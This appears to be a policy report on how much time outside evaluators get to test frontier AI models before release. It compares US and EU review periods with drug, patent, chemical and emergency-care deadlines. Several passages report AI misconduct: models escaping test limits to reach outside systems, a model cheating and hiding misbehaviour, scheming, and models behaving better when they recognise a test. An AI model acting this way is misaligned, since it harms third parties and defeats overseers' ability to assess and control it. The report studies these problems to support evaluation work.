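Developers can give evaluators more time without delaying a launch by sharing a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from earlier in its development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the candidates for release. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models.

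The weakness is that the model may change before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in 20 working days, and UK AISI says that how similar a proxy must be to the final model is an open scientific problem. A sensible compromise is to do the slow work on the checkpoint and repeat the automated tests on the final version. If the scores match, the earlier findings probably still apply, though the automated tests would miss any change in behaviour they don't measure.

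Deeper access can also save time. If evaluators can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they can estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer without asking hundreds of times. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, from asking the model questions with little background information to examining all its internal workings. They think deeper access or more information could partly make up for a short window. But they also note that evaluators need time to use the extra access, and that in a very short window they cannot even read all the documents.

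Longer testing windows require the developer's staff to supervise access for longer, and customers may wait longer for a better model. If the model finds security flaws, defenders also go without a useful tool during the wait. Nobody seems to have estimated these losses as economists have for delayed drugs, so it is hard to tell whether a third or fourth week of testing would be worthwhile. The losses are small if testing runs alongside work the developer would do before launch anyway, and larger if a finished model sits idle.

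Testing can also be dangerous. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests by two outside partners, which was outside the tests' intended limits. Longer tests give a powerful model with reduced safeguards more opportunities to do this. Better isolation would reduce the risk without shortening the tests.

### Danger before release

Some evaluators now think the weeks before launch are the wrong time to focus on. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said afterwards that external deployment "is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could act during training or internal tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)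 argues that no test of the final version could have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

The argument for earlier testing is strong for models that might act against their developers, but weaker for models that people might misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon usually gets access only when the developer releases the model, so tests shortly before launch can still prevent that harm. A developer that faces both risks needs early tests as well as tests shortly before launch.

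OpenAI has moved at least one check earlier. According to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before staff could use it internally. Apollo Research had already changed its priorities. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations second to research on how scheming arises, because researchers cannot use tests of today's models to predict what the next generation will do.

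In September 2026 the leading AI companies committed to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. The first results will come from small projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, studying models during training, testing and internal use. That is 24 person-months, far more than evaluators can fit into a one-week window, but the work covers much more than one release.

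Embedding evaluators in an AI company gives them more time but can make them more dependent on the company. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for full editorial control, payment that doesn't depend on findings, and openness about the access evaluators receive. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may still achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

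Embedded evaluators could also check claims that no short outside test can settle. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour. But if a later model shows fewer such signs, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't tell which in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

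## Review periods in AI rules and proposals

Outside evaluators usually get whatever time is left before the developer's launch. In 2026 the White House and some members of Congress put forward fixed periods instead, and a European code of practice already had one. These periods run from about three weeks to three months, but their length can matter less than whether they are minimums or maximums, and whether the developer can release the model when the period ends or must wait for permission. A developer could satisfy a maximum with a single day of access, while a minimum guarantees the evaluator some time. The American executive order now in force sets a maximum, and most of the texts that specify a period let the developer go ahead when it ends, even if the testers have not finished.

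### Up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" it to "other trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

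The framework offers "up to" 30 days, and the order sets no minimum. The developer also controls when the period starts and ends, because it decides when to hand over the model and when it plans to release it.

The order counts the window back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If partners have the model for some weeks before the public does, the government may be able to continue testing it during that time, but the order doesn't guarantee this.

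The window applies only to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking ability would apparently not be covered. The order sets no time limit for the NSA's decision. Developers can request the decision while a model is still in development, which would avoid using any of the 30 days, but a late request could reduce the time left for testing.

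The order has no provision for extending the period, or for pausing it while testers wait for a missing document or a working connection. It also has no rule for what happens if they are still testing on day 30. In practice these gaps favour release, because taking part is voluntary and section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline, but release under the order needs no approval and can go ahead if officials run out of time.

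### Why 90 days became 30

An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but abruptly rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Trump said he was concerned that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

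Politico's sources described three camps in the administration. Sacks wanted to put innovation first. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which foreign adversaries might turn into weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models. The order largely follows this third approach.

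Accounts conflict on whether the rejected draft's 90-day review was mandatory. LaCasse describes it as voluntary and the signed order as almost identical apart from the length of the review. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory review with formal powers of evaluation. On LaCasse's account, the government lost up to 60 days that developers might never have given it anyway. The change would be much larger if The Next Web is right, because the government would have lost the power to require any testing.

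Neither account includes an estimate of how long the tests take. The 30 days look like a political bargain, as many statutory deadlines are. The companies whose models the government would test welcomed the result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework roughly on time. An official confirmed its completion on 3 August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A few days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed the open questions, including how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary.

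Publishing the framework would have settled most of the open questions, but the government had still not done so by 13 October. That day, Conner (2026) described the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system. It was unclear which models the system covered and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. If they can't, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models even if the developers want to provide it.

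Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) also think the system has become stricter in practice than the order suggests. They write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Even without a legal duty to wait, a company might well hesitate to release a model over officials' objections if it sells to the government or fears a harsher law. An unfinished test could then hold up a launch after the 30 days, which is the opposite of the order's default.

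Researchers could study the FDA's deadlines because the time limits and approval dates were public. The same information about AI reviews is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the government usually gets 30 days or three days, or whether it tends to reach its conclusions just before the deadline.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA's director has a leading part in setting the threshold and also decides which models cross it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. It concedes that this would add time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Under a 30-day ceiling, however, the assessors'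 work could reduce the time left for testing. The proposal would work better if the assessors checked the benchmark before a model arrived for review.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline does not itself set how long the auditors will have to do their work. If several companies compete for the same few auditors in December, some audits may start with very small teams.

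### Proposals for a minimum period

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed the Secure AI Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that the developer would not need the government's approval to release the model and would not have to fix anything the NSA found.

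In September Warner tried to pass a bill with a longer minimum period of 45 days, but a Republican objection blocked it. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner will keep pressing for it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The word "most" allows exceptions, since a routine automated test may need less time and a new kind of test may need more. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, contains a similar line.

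These periods are easier to compare in working days, ignoring public holidays. Warner's 21 calendar days contain 15 working days, fewer than the European figure. Forty-five days contain 31 to 33. The executive order's 30 days contain 20 to 22, so the longest period the American government can expect under the order is about the minimum that the European code considers adequate for a typical evaluation.

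A minimum review period guarantees testers only time. To be useful, a rule would also need to guarantee them an adequate connection to the model and at least a short repeat test if the model changes before release. Even then, a 21-day minimum would not entitle testers to a fourth week if they needed one.

### A deadline that releases the model

Of these proposals, an AI developer's own blueprint for regulation most clearly allows a release to go ahead if the reviewer misses a deadline. The blueprint would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

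Suppose, with invented numbers, that CAISI can complete eight thorough evaluations a year within the deadline and that developers release twelve models. Four models would be released before CAISI had finished evaluating them. CAISI could avoid this by doing two-thirds as much work on each model, and its annual report would then show twelve evaluations, all on time. Automatic release at the deadline would also give developers a reason to answer CAISI's questions slowly, unless the review period paused while CAISI waited for a reply.

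The case for this default is that an underfunded agency should not be able to keep a useful product off the market by failing to act. That concern is real, since the EPA's reviews of new chemicals grew much longer after Congress required companies in 2016 to wait for a finding. But under the blueprint, CAISI could not block a model even if it finished its review on time, so developers would already have considerable protection against a slow or overcautious agency.

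### Time limits in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the best-documented of the bills before Congress, puts its time limits mostly on the government's power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and it went to two committees (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The details below come from the July version.

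The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no waiting period before a model's release. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, including their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them, but they could publish it on launch day. A developer that gave outside testers two days would apparently comply, as long as it described their role honestly.

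The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether they keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. The verifier would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. The reports would cover the developer's overall management of risk, so none would have to coincide with a launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and its successor in February 2026. A verifier reporting every six months could have issued no report while Opus 4.5 was the newest Opus model.

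However, the verifier would not have to finish its work within a fixed period. The developer would have to provide documents, staff and systems promptly on request, and the verifier would have to describe any serious limits on its access in its report. This should make it harder to present a hurried assessment as a complete one.

The bill also gives verifiers a strong reason to be thorough. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This unusually direct penalty for wrongful clearance could also encourage defensive reports that list every conceivable weakness, much as the fear of lawsuits lengthened environmental reviews. The bill limits this somewhat by treating mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh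 its catastrophic risk, so a verifier has to consider what society would lose without the model.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, so the two in sequence could last 135 days without renewal. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding.

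When these periods run out, the developer can resume. The developer could also ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. These rules protect companies against an agency that stops a model and then never decides whether to allow it. They could also give testers more time than they get before most launches, since the longest documented access before a release is about four weeks. But that time becomes available only after someone has found signs of an imminent catastrophe, and a short test before release is a poor way to find them.

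### Bills that would require approval or allow a veto

Two stronger bills appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

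Hashim and colleagues mention no review period, extension or power to stop the clock in either bill. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement implies that a model stays unreleased until the regulator decides, as a new chemical does at the EPA. If the bill doesn't limit how long a decision can take, developers would probably demand a limit before it became law, and an understaffed regulator could then be in the EPA's position.

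If the SAFE AI Act requires officials to confirm that a model meets the standards, the release is delayed until they do. If it only gives the secretary a right to object, the release can go ahead when officials don't respond. Fixed access periods would matter less under this bill than under the others, because evaluators who already work inside the company don't have to wait for the developer to hand over a finished model.

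Neither bill would take full effect soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main requirements would begin in July 2028. Only the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

Senate leaders have also discussed letting the government block unsafe models, a decision that companies could challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were running the negotiations, and that the main dispute was over who would test the models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

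As of 4 December 2026, none of these bills was law. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Competition and the time that tests need

AI companies opposed the 90-day draft, arguing that mandatory testing would slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, who face no equivalent requirement. They also feared it would set a precedent for government control over the release of technology.

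The objection has some merit for a 90-day review. If one had begun only when Claude Opus 4.5 was ready for sale, it would have ended around the time the model's successor came out, and customers would have missed most of the period in which the model was worth having.

The effect of a 30-day hold on competition is easy to overstate. The hold delays each model's release by 30 days, but the delays do not accumulate across models if the developer keeps working on the successor during the hold. A company three months ahead of its rivals would be two months ahead in the market. It would also lose a month's sales of each model and a month of learning from users, which could slow its later work somewhat.

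Supporters of longer review periods can point to work that evaluators have been unable to do in short ones. Warner's original minimum of three weeks is within the range that Charnock and colleagues consider too short to find much beyond obvious weaknesses. A human uplift study in which people spend two weeks on a task also needs time for recruitment and analysis, so it would be much easier to fit into 45 days than 21.

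Thirty days may be closer to enough for the executive order's narrower purpose, because computers can run many hacking tests in parallel and the agencies can build their benchmark before a model arrives. A month is harder to defend as a maximum for biological risks, or for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Present evidence best supports a minimum review period of about a month that runs alongside other launch work, with more time when early results are worrying. This would burden developers fairly little and give evaluators more time than most have had. Nobody has shown that a 45-day review would catch dangers that a 30-day review would miss, so that choice deserves less attention than what happens to a model when testing has produced alarming but incomplete results. Under the order as written, and under Warner's 21-day bill, the developer could still release the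 model.

| Text | Period | Ceiling or floor | Who starts the clock | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Ceiling | Developer | Order silent, but gives no power to stop release |
| Rejected draft of the order | 90 days | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | At least 21 days before release | Floor | Developer | Developer may release without approval |
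| Warner's September bill | At least 45 days | Floor | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Floor | Developer | No official approval needed |
| Developer's blueprint | A deadline for CAISI | Ceiling | Unclear | Developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act (July), verifiers' reports | At least one every six months | Ceiling on the gap between reports | Verifier | No effect on release |
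| FRONTIER Act (July), emergency orders | 45 days, then 90 | Ceiling on the restriction | Commerce secretary | Restriction ends unless renewed |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | – | – | Model waits for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | None reported | – | – | Unclear |

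## What the cases share and where they differ

The patent office provides the best evidence that less time leads to worse decisions. Evidence from other bodies with speed targets is weaker, often because nobody has recorded the errors.

| Case | Speed target | Who loses if the review is late | If time runs out | What researchers counted as error | Evidence that time pressure causes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
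| Drug deadlines | Ceiling of 6 or 10 months | The FDA, which could lose fee income | Drug stays off the market | Safety withdrawals, new warnings, safety alerts | Moderate for warnings, weak for withdrawals |
| Drug approvals before holidays | Informal target | Nobody, officially | Drug stays off the market | Reports of side effects and deaths | Weak, though the surge in approvals is well established |
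| Patents | Time allotment and quota | The examiner, through appraisals | In effect, a grant | US patents that Europe or Japan refused | Strong |
| Environmental reviews | Ceilings of 1 and 2 years | The agency, which a sponsor can take to court | Case usually stays open | Very little since the limits began | Almost none |
| New chemicals | Ceiling of 90 days | The EPA and its scientists | Before 2016 the company could go ahead; now it waits | No error rate, only disputed assessments | Testimony about pressure |
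| AI models before release | Launch date | The evaluator, whose tests remain unfinished | Developer can release the model | Tests that evaluators could not do | Testimony, with no controlled comparison |

In most of these cases, the reviewers themselves face consequences if they are late, while the harm from a hasty clearance falls mainly on other people, such as patients, competitors or a plant's neighbours.

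### Effects that recur

Bunching before deadlines is the easiest effect to establish. Drug approvals cluster before official deadlines and holidays, and patent examiners finish nearly half of their first actions just before a deadline. Bunching seems to be absent at the EPA after 2016, because suspensions removed the date staff would have hurried to meet. Nobody has published the detailed timings needed to look for it in environmental reviews or AI tests.

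Only the patent studies directly measure a drop in searching. Examiners with fewer hours raise fewer objections for obviousness and find a smaller share of the prior art. At the FDA, drugs approved near the deadline may go before advisory committees less often, but the statistical evidence is weak. AI evaluators have named particular tests they had no time to run. They have an interest in asking for more time, but their accounts are specific enough for a developer to dispute, and METR and Apollo published theirs.

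Time pressure should favour whichever decision takes the least work, so the likely error differs between review bodies. For patent examiners the easiest decision is to grant, and examiners with less time do grant more patents. At the EPA before 2016, the easiest decision was to drop the case, which allowed the chemical to go on sale. Since then it has been to agree with the company to suspend the review, which delays the chemical. For drugs, researchers lack the data on refusals needed to tell which error time pressure favours. In AI testing, Apollo Research avoided the choice by giving no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

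At the EPA, companies agreed to suspend the official time limit in almost every case, so work moved outside it. The same probably happens in environmental reviews, since agencies control when the two-year limit begins. Companies in the FDA's voucher scheme sent in data before their formal applications, which may have been a sensible way to save time. The patent studies give no sign that work moved outside the time limit.

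The EPA is the only case with documented punishment of staff who raised problems. Its inspector general substantiated three scientists' claims of retaliation. AI evaluators depend on developers for access, which suggests a similar pressure on whole organisations. Staff at the FDA and the patent office have complained about having too little time, which is a different problem from retaliation. The lack of documented cases elsewhere is only mildly reassuring, because it took formal complaints and a long investigation to establish the ones at the EPA.

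### Harder files, too few staff or closer surveillance

The errors could also have a cause other than speed, since harder files may take until the deadline to review and lead to problems later because they were risky from the start. The patent studies address this best, because supervisors assign applications more or less at random and Frakes and Wasserman compare each examiner with that examiner's own earlier record.

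The drug studies cannot rule out that differences between drugs explain the link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Carpenter and colleagues adjust for the disease and the drug's novelty, and they get similar results when they change the two-month window that defines "near the deadline". They acknowledge that differences they omitted could still explain the result. Schick and colleagues say the link loses statistical significance once they account for such differences and correct the data.

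Newer evidence supports part of the harder-files explanation. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 560 drugs and biologics the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. Among the 260 most recent, those whose reviews took more than 400 days had their first safety action (a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety communication) in about a sixth of the time other products took. Long reviews therefore seem to be a sign of riskier drugs, although the estimate is very imprecise.

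A drug approved after 400 days has missed the original deadline even for a standard drug, so Carpenter's comparison would put it in the group approved at other times, and any problems with it would count against that group. The difficulty of the reviews could still explain part of the gap between the groups if reviewers finished many moderately hard drugs just before the deadline.

Staff shortages could also explain the harm. They are unlikely to explain the patent results, because a promotion cuts one examiner's hours by formula while the rest of the office stays the same. At the FDA, bunching remains after Carpenter and colleagues adjust for the number of staff. Their safety estimates adjust for the year and for the disease, which largely determines which division reviews the drug, but not for staff numbers. The estimates could therefore miss the effect of one division losing staff in one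 year, which might cause more of its reviews to run up to the deadline and also make them worse.

When a review body has too few staff and a fixed deadline, the shortage and the deadline cause the harm together. Staff with enough time would not need to rush, and an overworked division without a deadline could let its queue grow instead. Nobody can separate the two causes at the EPA, because the 2016 law left the programme with about five times as many full assessments and almost the same number of people. The remedy could be more staff, a longer deadline or both.

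Closer surveillance is the weakest of the rival explanations. If regulators have become better at finding side effects, recent drugs will look more dangerous than old ones, so there is good reason to distrust comparisons of drugs from before and after 1992. But better detection would not explain a difference between drugs of the same age unless the FDA watched those approved near the deadline more closely. Cohen and colleagues similarly avoid the problem by comparing drugs approved in the same year for the same disease, though their method does not rule out differences in how difficult the drugs were to review.

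Congress gave the FDA stronger surveillance powers in 2007, which offers a partial test of how surveillance affects safety actions. Doernberg and colleagues found that 20.7 per cent of products approved before the change had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4 per cent of those approved after it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but better detection should have raised the percentage. Among products that had an action within five years, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Stronger powers may therefore have affected when the FDA acted more than how often.

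### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

The best evidence that a speed target can do good comes from hospitals. From 2004, emergency departments in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government cut this target to 95 per cent in 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

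Early reports described both faster care and a good deal of gaming. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. But some hospitals drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials measured performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Official figures for 2004/05 put 96 per cent of patients within the limit, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said their stay was that short. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but nobody systematically audited the hospitals' figures.

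Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* reached a more favourable conclusion. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England, it found large improvements between 2003 and 2006 and none of the side effects that critics had predicted. New Zealand's experience with a six-hour target was closer to Bevan and Hood's account. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) found that some hospitals had moved patients to short-stay units that existed only in name.

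This evidence does not establish whether patients were better off. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied this question using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no data on waits from before the target and no English hospitals without a target to use as a comparison, so they relied on the spike in the number of patients leaving just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the visits that were much shorter or longer, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each point without the target.

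Comparing death rates was harder, because patients who stay longer are usually sicker. The target moved some of these patients into the last hour before the limit, which would raise the death rate in that hour even if their care was unchanged. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate to expect from the new mix:

expected rate = s × A + (1 − s) × B

Here s is the share of patients who would have left in that hour anyway, A is their estimated death rate without the target, and B is the same rate for the patients the target moved forward. If the observed death rate is lower than the expected rate, the target appears to have saved lives.

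The observed 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, a 14 per cent reduction. After a year, the reduction in deaths was about 3 per cent. The target shortened the average stay by 21 minutes for affected patients, and by 59 minutes for those whose stay it brought under the limit. The researchers estimate that 17,800 more patients survived at least 30 days in 2012/13 because of the target.

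The method works only if staff did not choose which patients to hurry based on how ill they were. The hurried patients were similar to the rest in age and in how often they came by ambulance. They had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate understate the benefit. Staff also had little choice about whom to hurry, because usually only three or four patients were near the four-hour limit at once, with about as many doctors on duty. But staff may have kept some unstable patients past four hours for reasons that the records do not show, in which case the estimate would overstate the benefit.

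The pattern of deaths makes it more likely that the target itself reduced them. The target shortened stays most for patients with the most serious diagnoses, and deaths also fell most in that group. Deaths fell for strokes and lung disease, where quick treatment can matter, but not measurably for cancer. Nearly half of the time saved came from shorter waits before treatment.

The target also distorted decisions. Doctors admitted 12 per cent more patients than expected, but the extra patients got little additional treatment on the wards, so many of these admissions seem to have been a way to meet the target. Payments to hospitals rose by about 5 per cent. Even so, Gruber and colleagues put the cost at $43,000 per year of life saved, cautiously assuming that the benefit lasted only a year.

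The records may have missed some of the harm because they start when a patient enters the department. They would not include time spent in an ambulance outside, or the wait of someone elsewhere who needed that ambulance. The same health service had targets for new outpatients, which one hospital met by postponing follow-up appointments for eye patients. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary report that 25 of these patients lost their sight over two years.

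The four-hour target differed from most speed targets mainly because waiting was itself the danger. An untreated stroke gets worse by the minute. English data summarised in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* suggest one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission is delayed by six to eight hours. Patients who need a new drug also suffer while they wait, but a longer review does not make the drug itself more dangerous.

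A speed target is much less risky when the easiest decision under pressure leads to a closer look. A doctor who was still unsure at three hours and fifty minutes could admit the patient, which was fairly safe because a specialist would continue the investigation. A patent examiner who is unsure grants the patent, and usually nobody looks at it again.

Even a useful target cannot replace capacity. According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, attendances rose and hospitals stopped meeting the 95 per cent target nationally in July 2015.

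### What carries over to AI evaluation

FDA reviewers hurry because they will be penalised for missing a deadline, whereas AI evaluators run out of time when the developer launches the model. The evaluators are more like patent examiners who, after a promotion, get fewer hours for the same kind of application. The finding that examiners then search less is therefore the most relevant one for AI testing. The size of the effect will not carry over, because an examiner decides the case while an evaluator only reports to the developer.

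When testing time runs out, the developer can release the model, much as companies could sell new chemicals before 2016, so the main risk of unfinished testing is that an unsafe model is released. A law that made developers wait for approval would shift the risk towards delay, as the 2016 change did at the EPA.

Any of this will be hard to measure because there are so few models. Suppose 10 per cent of thoroughly tested models and 20 per cent of hurriedly tested ones later proved to have a serious flaw. A study would need about 200 models in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, but CAISI had completed just over 40 assessments by May 2026. Models also differ from one another, and each generation is more capable than the last, so the effects of a change in testing time could easily be confused with those of a change in capability.

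Harder cases would also distort a comparison of short and long AI tests, but in the opposite direction from the one that worries drug researchers. The UK AI Security Institute plans longer testing for models with worrying results, so a simple comparison might suggest that long tests cause problems. AI evaluators have an advantage over drug reviewers because they can give copies of the same model to several teams and randomly assign each team a different amount of time.

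Researchers would also need to know which released models had flaws. Doctors report drug side effects, though incompletely, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack will try to hide it. Developers can search their usage records, which might expose some problems faster than drug monitoring does, but outsiders rarely see those records. The best-known models will also attract the most scrutiny after release. Closer surveillance would therefore be a more serious rival explanation for differences in the flaws found in AI models than for differences in the side effects found in drugs.

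A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, which no drug or patent application can do. Repeating tests that the model recognises may reveal nothing new, so the link between review hours and missed flaws could be weaker for this behaviour than for patents.

Developers can correct some mistakes quickly, which is an argument for shorter reviews. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards or withdraw the model within hours, whereas cancelling a bad patent can take years. But a company cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. A correction also doesn't help people the model has already harmed, and some of the worst possible harms, such as a biological attack, could result from a single use.

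The emergency department result applies best to models already in use. If a developer's staff are using a model that may act against them, or the public is using one with a newly discovered weakness, the danger continues while evaluators work, and a deadline for a first finding could protect people. The result applies less well to a finished model that nobody is using yet. Delay still has drawbacks, but the model does no harm during the review.

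## Performance measures for AI evaluation bodies

An AI evaluation body spends its funders' money and can hold up other people's products, so its funders will reasonably want to know whether it does its job well. Counts and deadlines are the easiest measures to track, but on their own they reward shallow testing. The table lists eight candidate measures, the most likely way a body would game each one, and a practical check.

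| Measure | Where the figure comes from | How a body could game it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of evaluations | Register of finished tests | Run light tests, or count each version of a model separately | List each test's depth, and the models the body never received |
| Days to report | Dates of first access and of the report | Start counting late, or issue a thin report | Publish total time as well as working time |
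| Share of risk areas covered | Checklist fixed in advance | Run one token test per area | Grade each area as untested, screened or examined in depth |
| Elicitation effort | Logs of staff hours, attempts and computing | Repeat cheap runs that add nothing | Show how much the last part of the effort raised the score |
| Agreement with a blind second team | Repeat test by people who have not seen the first result | Share tools, or clear nearly everything | Compare the problems each team found |
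| Serious flaws found after release | Incident reports and developers' usage records | Define "serious" narrowly, or warn about everything | Let an outside panel judge each case, and count false alarms |
| Accuracy of stated confidence | Probabilities written down before anyone knows the answer | Say 50 per cent every time | Compare the score with that of constant guessing |
| Planted-flaw tests | Doctored models mixed with real ones | Recognise the doctored models and take extra care | Let an outsider make them, and compare the hours spent |

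### Output, speed and effort

A count of finished evaluations, such as CAISI's total of more than 40, helps with budgeting but doesn't show how much work went into each one. METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 with 10 business days of access. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own. A yearly total would count that assessment and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as one each, although the report assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

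The number of days a body takes to report is a fairer measure of service, but a quick answer may be incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident only after they began gathering material for METR in August.

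Publishing the first three early was still sensible. A speed measure should therefore record the dates of both the provisional and final answers. Further review can also add little. When Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, it found no other incident as serious.

Coverage and elicitation effort come closer to measuring an evaluation's depth. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state the claim under test, the tools and safeguards in use, the number of attempts, the time and computing used, and the checks for cheating. It cites a hacking test in which UK AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the largest budget.

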